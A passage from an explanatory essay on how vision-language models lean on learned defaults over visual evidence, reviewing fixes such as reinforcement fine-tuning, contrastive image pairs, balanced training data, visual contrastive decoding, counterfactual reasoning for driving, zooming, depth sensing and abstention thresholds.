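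During training, Qwen3.5-4B generated eight answers to each question. Each answer scored 0.7 for being correct and 0.3 for being properly formatted. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average. If all eight are properly formatted and two are correct, the average is 0.475, so the correct answers are 0.525 above it and the wrong ones 0.175 below. A lucky guess scores as much as a careful reading, so the method can discourage guessing only because guesses at these questions almost always fail.

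The team trained a separate version of the model for each kind of new question, using 440 images, and left the image encoder unchanged. On the other 100 images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points. For questions written from the image alone, it rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. The gain partly carried over to 200 questions from other sources, where the original model scored 40.9% and the trained versions scored between 48.6% and 58.4%. Some of these questions concern pictures that defy common sense, and 40 come from a test of priors, but the paper gives only a combined score for all 200.

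Part of the improvement may come from better formatting. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this for their own test images and consider the other sources unaffected, but a model that has learned to finish its answers properly would score higher on those too. The team also did not repeat the blind test after training. That matters because, when Brown and colleagues trained a video model on questions about indoor spaces, its score rose almost as much without the videos as with them. Ordinary accuracy probably did not fall far, since the other sources include standard questions about charts and mathematics, but there are no scores for the trained versions on the original 540 questions.

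### Training on paired and balanced pictures

In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues found that, on average across 1,000 examples, a model gave captions a higher probability with no picture than with the matching one.

They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters on about 11,000 pairs of similar pictures that differed in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. For a caption $y$, a matching picture $v^{+}$ and a contradicting picture $v^{-}$, the training increases both

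$$\log P(y \mid v^{+}) - \log P(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \log P(y) - \log P(y \mid v^{-}),$$

compared with the model's starting values. The first difference is what the right picture adds to the caption's probability, and the second is what the wrong picture takes away. Both pictures have their own caption and take both roles, so the model cannot succeed by rejecting whatever looks edited.

One of the models improved by more than 20% on a test for invented details, by about 10% on general tests and by about 4% on tests of visual skill. Its score fell slightly on ScienceQA, where pictures hardly matter. Gains were largest on the benchmarks that depended most on pictures, as one would expect if the training made the model rely more on the image. But these benchmarks do not separate examples that match the defaults from examples that contradict them, so they measure the effect on defaults only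 indirectly.

Other projects use similar pairs. *Learning More from Less* (2026) trains a model to assign the right answer a higher probability when it is shown the original chart than when it is shown an altered one. *CF-VLM* (2025) mixes ordinary and altered examples in equal numbers, which should keep a model from learning that the unusual answer is always right.

Balancing the training set is another way to stop one answer from being usual. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, asked models which of nine regions of a picture contained an object. They trained the models on 1,296 computer-made images, each with one coloured shape on a black background, and placed the shapes equally often in every position. For comparison, they also trained on about 1,300 questions about photographs, balanced by position and kind of object, and on 161,086 questions about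 photographs without any balancing. The table shows accuracy on other real photographs, where guessing gives 11%:

| Model | Before | Balanced synthetic images | Balanced photographs | Unbalanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 43% | 67% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 65% | 64% | 26% |
| Molmo | 37% | 58% | 45% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 60% | 61% | 20% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

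Four of the models learned something from plain shapes on black that helped them with photographs. The harm from the large unbalanced set is harder to interpret. LLaVA-NeXT's score of 0% is far worse than guessing, so the training probably disrupted how it answered as well as biasing it. The large set was also more than a hundred times the size of the balanced ones. Training on only 1,300 of the unbalanced questions would separate the effect of balance from that of size.

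Balancing the positions of objects in training images addresses only one ability. A developer would still have to balance leg counts, light directions and much else, and would have to anticipate each regularity. Training on drawn animals with unusual numbers of legs, for example, helped models much less with other altered objects.

### Subtracting the scores from a distorted picture

Visual contrastive decoding needs no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran a model on a picture $v$ and again on a noisy copy $v'$. They then combined the two scores for each possible next word $y$:

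$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid v) - \alpha\,s(y \mid v').$$

Here $s(y \mid v)$ is the model's score for the word before it converts scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction. The noise is meant to hide the evidence and leave the usual answer. For instance, when Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the models favoured "yellow" and "green".

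The earlier example of the traffic light shows how the correction can work. The prior favours "green" by 6.9 in log-odds. A model that gives the evidence only 0.4 of its proper weight counts a sharp view of a red lamp as −5.5, so "green" still wins by 1.4. If noise hides the lamp completely, "green" wins by 6.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected log-odds are

$$2 \times 1.4 - 6.9 = -4.1,$$

and the model answers "red" with odds of about 60 to 1. Despite the subtraction, the prior keeps its full strength of 6.9. What changes is the weight of the evidence, which doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

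The correction fails if noise lowers the score of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. It could also strengthen a default that depends on a visible cue. If noise hides the heights of two objects as well as the evidence about their distance, the formula doubles the influence of both kinds of information.

In the original tests, contrastive decoding raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced most of this improvement to two side effects. One was that the model answered "yes" more often. Half of the correct answers were "yes", but on one set of questions LLaVA-1.5-7B gave that answer only 39.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised the share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too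 often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. On the first set, simply changing close decisions to "yes" gave higher accuracy than contrastive decoding, at 89.6%.

The other side effect came from an extra rule that discards improbable words. Leng and colleagues had drawn answers at random according to their probabilities, so a model that was 91% sure of "no" would sometimes answer "yes". The rule prevents many such errors with or without the subtraction. When Yin and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable word, the method lowered LLaVA's score on a general test of perception from 1,475 to 1,390.

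Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, designed a test that avoids both side effects. It shows 2,000 photographs and asks which of five objects is present. Some of the wrong options are objects that often accompany the ones shown. The table compares four versions of contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% without any:

| What differs in the second run | Questions on which the correction favours the right object | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
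|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the picture (the 2023 method) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| A misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the image tokens that receive little attention (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Image tokens altered according to attention (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The original method usually pushed in the wrong direction, so pushing harder made it worse. AvisC, by contrast, improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question type, so the principle works if the second run isolates the wrong answer well enough. But the photographs in CONCOR are ordinary and the models date from 2023, so the results do not show whether AvisC would help a current model with a five-legged dog. *Mask What Matters* (2026) also tries to isolate the wrong answer, but it removes the most important visual evidence instead of adding noise. *ClearSight* (2025)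 notes that contrastive decoding also slows answers and makes the text less coherent.

### Reasoning, closer views and extra measurements

Reasoning can help a model make better use of what it has encoded, but it cannot add facts about the scene. *C-CoT* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has a driving model reason about counterfactual actions, or what would happen if the car acted differently. The model describes the scene, names the most critical road user and rates the current risk. It then judges nine plans, in each of which the car speeds up, holds speed or slows down for the first second, then does any one of the three for the next two seconds. Finally, it picks a plan and draws a path.

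The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples from reconstructed junction accidents and removed parts of the reasoning to see what each contributed:

| Version | Dangerous scenes recognised | Paths that led to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.7% | 5.03% |
| Trained, no reasoning | – | 4.72% |
| Trained, all steps except the nine plans | 78.0% | 3.69% |
| Trained, all steps | 81.9% | 3.52% |

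Judging the nine plans lowered the collision rate by only 0.17 points, or roughly one collision in a test set of about 500 examples. The other reasoning steps helped much more. Performance in safe scenes did not suffer, but the team tested the model only on scenes from the same collection.

The model also received the measured paths of vehicles within 30 metres. Unlike the reasoning, the actual positions of these vehicles could not have come from a prior. Tian and colleagues did not test the model without these measurements, so how much of the benefit came from them is unknown.

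Zooming in can supply detail that the model lost when it first processed the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tested this on altered pictures by adding boxes, outlines, crops or enlarged views of the relevant part. Crops and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The researchers had chosen the right region in advance, but an agent would have to find it. A model that expects four legs may not zoom in to check for a fifth. Crops can also remove context that the model needs, as they did when GPT-5.5 answered questions about organs.

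A second viewpoint adds evidence about distance. If a camera with focal length $f$ moves sideways by $B$, an object at distance $Z$ shifts in the picture by

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}.$$

In the earlier example, a vase 3 metres away appears higher in the frame than a rug 6 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres shifts the vase by 33 pixels and the rug by 17. The larger shift means the vase must be nearer, whatever its height in the frame.

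Models do not necessarily use the visual evidence they are given. In *MindEdit-Bench*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models three photographs of each of 120 rooms and asked about the layout, including how it would change if someone moved an object. The photographs together contained the information needed to answer, but the models had to combine them. The models' average scores on the six tasks ranged from 8% to 31%, while people scored 81% to 97%.

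A depth sensor avoids that step by measuring distance directly. Dan's tests suggest this would help, since models that misjudged gaps in a picture answered correctly when they also had a map of the scene from above. But a sensor corrects only defaults about what it measures. Waymo's cars have lidar and still drove into closed lanes, because a closed lane has the same shape as an open one.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

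A model could also decline to answer and hand the decision to a person or a simpler safety system. A common method is to set a confidence threshold, so that the model acts on an answer only if it assigns that answer a probability above, for example, 95%.

A confident default can pass such a threshold. In the traffic-light example, a model that weighed the evidence correctly gave "green" a probability of 91% when the red lamp was in fog, so it would hand over control. If the encoder lost the lamp altogether, the model would have only its prior, the probability of "green" would rise to 99.9%, and the car would drive on. Testing the model's confidence on ordinary roads would not reveal this problem, because "green" is correct in 999 of 1,000 such scenes.

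Models that are given the option to abstain may use it too rarely or too often. When Mayer and colleagues tested models on rare anatomy, the models made far more mistakes on the rare images, but leading models chose "unsure" no more often for them. Liu and colleagues asked mostly small models about distance, and the models almost always chose "not sure" when they could, which would make them useless for driving.

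A better signal might be how much the answer depends on the picture. The system could rerun the question with a grey image and hand over if the probabilities barely changed. This would catch the lost lamp, but it would also flag many correct answers, such as "yellow" for an ordinary banana, and miss defaults that depend on a visible cue.

Another option is to detect unfamiliar pictures by comparing the model's internal vectors for them with those for the training pictures. This might flag an overturned lorry, but it might also flag harmless snow and miss a few cones across a lane. False alarms could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerously atypical, and a detector flags 95% of these scenes and 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A car that stopped for each alarm would itself be dangerous, and a person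 who had to review them all might stop paying attention.

Handing the question to a person also helps only if that person answers correctly. In Austin, the remote assistant gave the Waymo car a wrong answer about the school bus.
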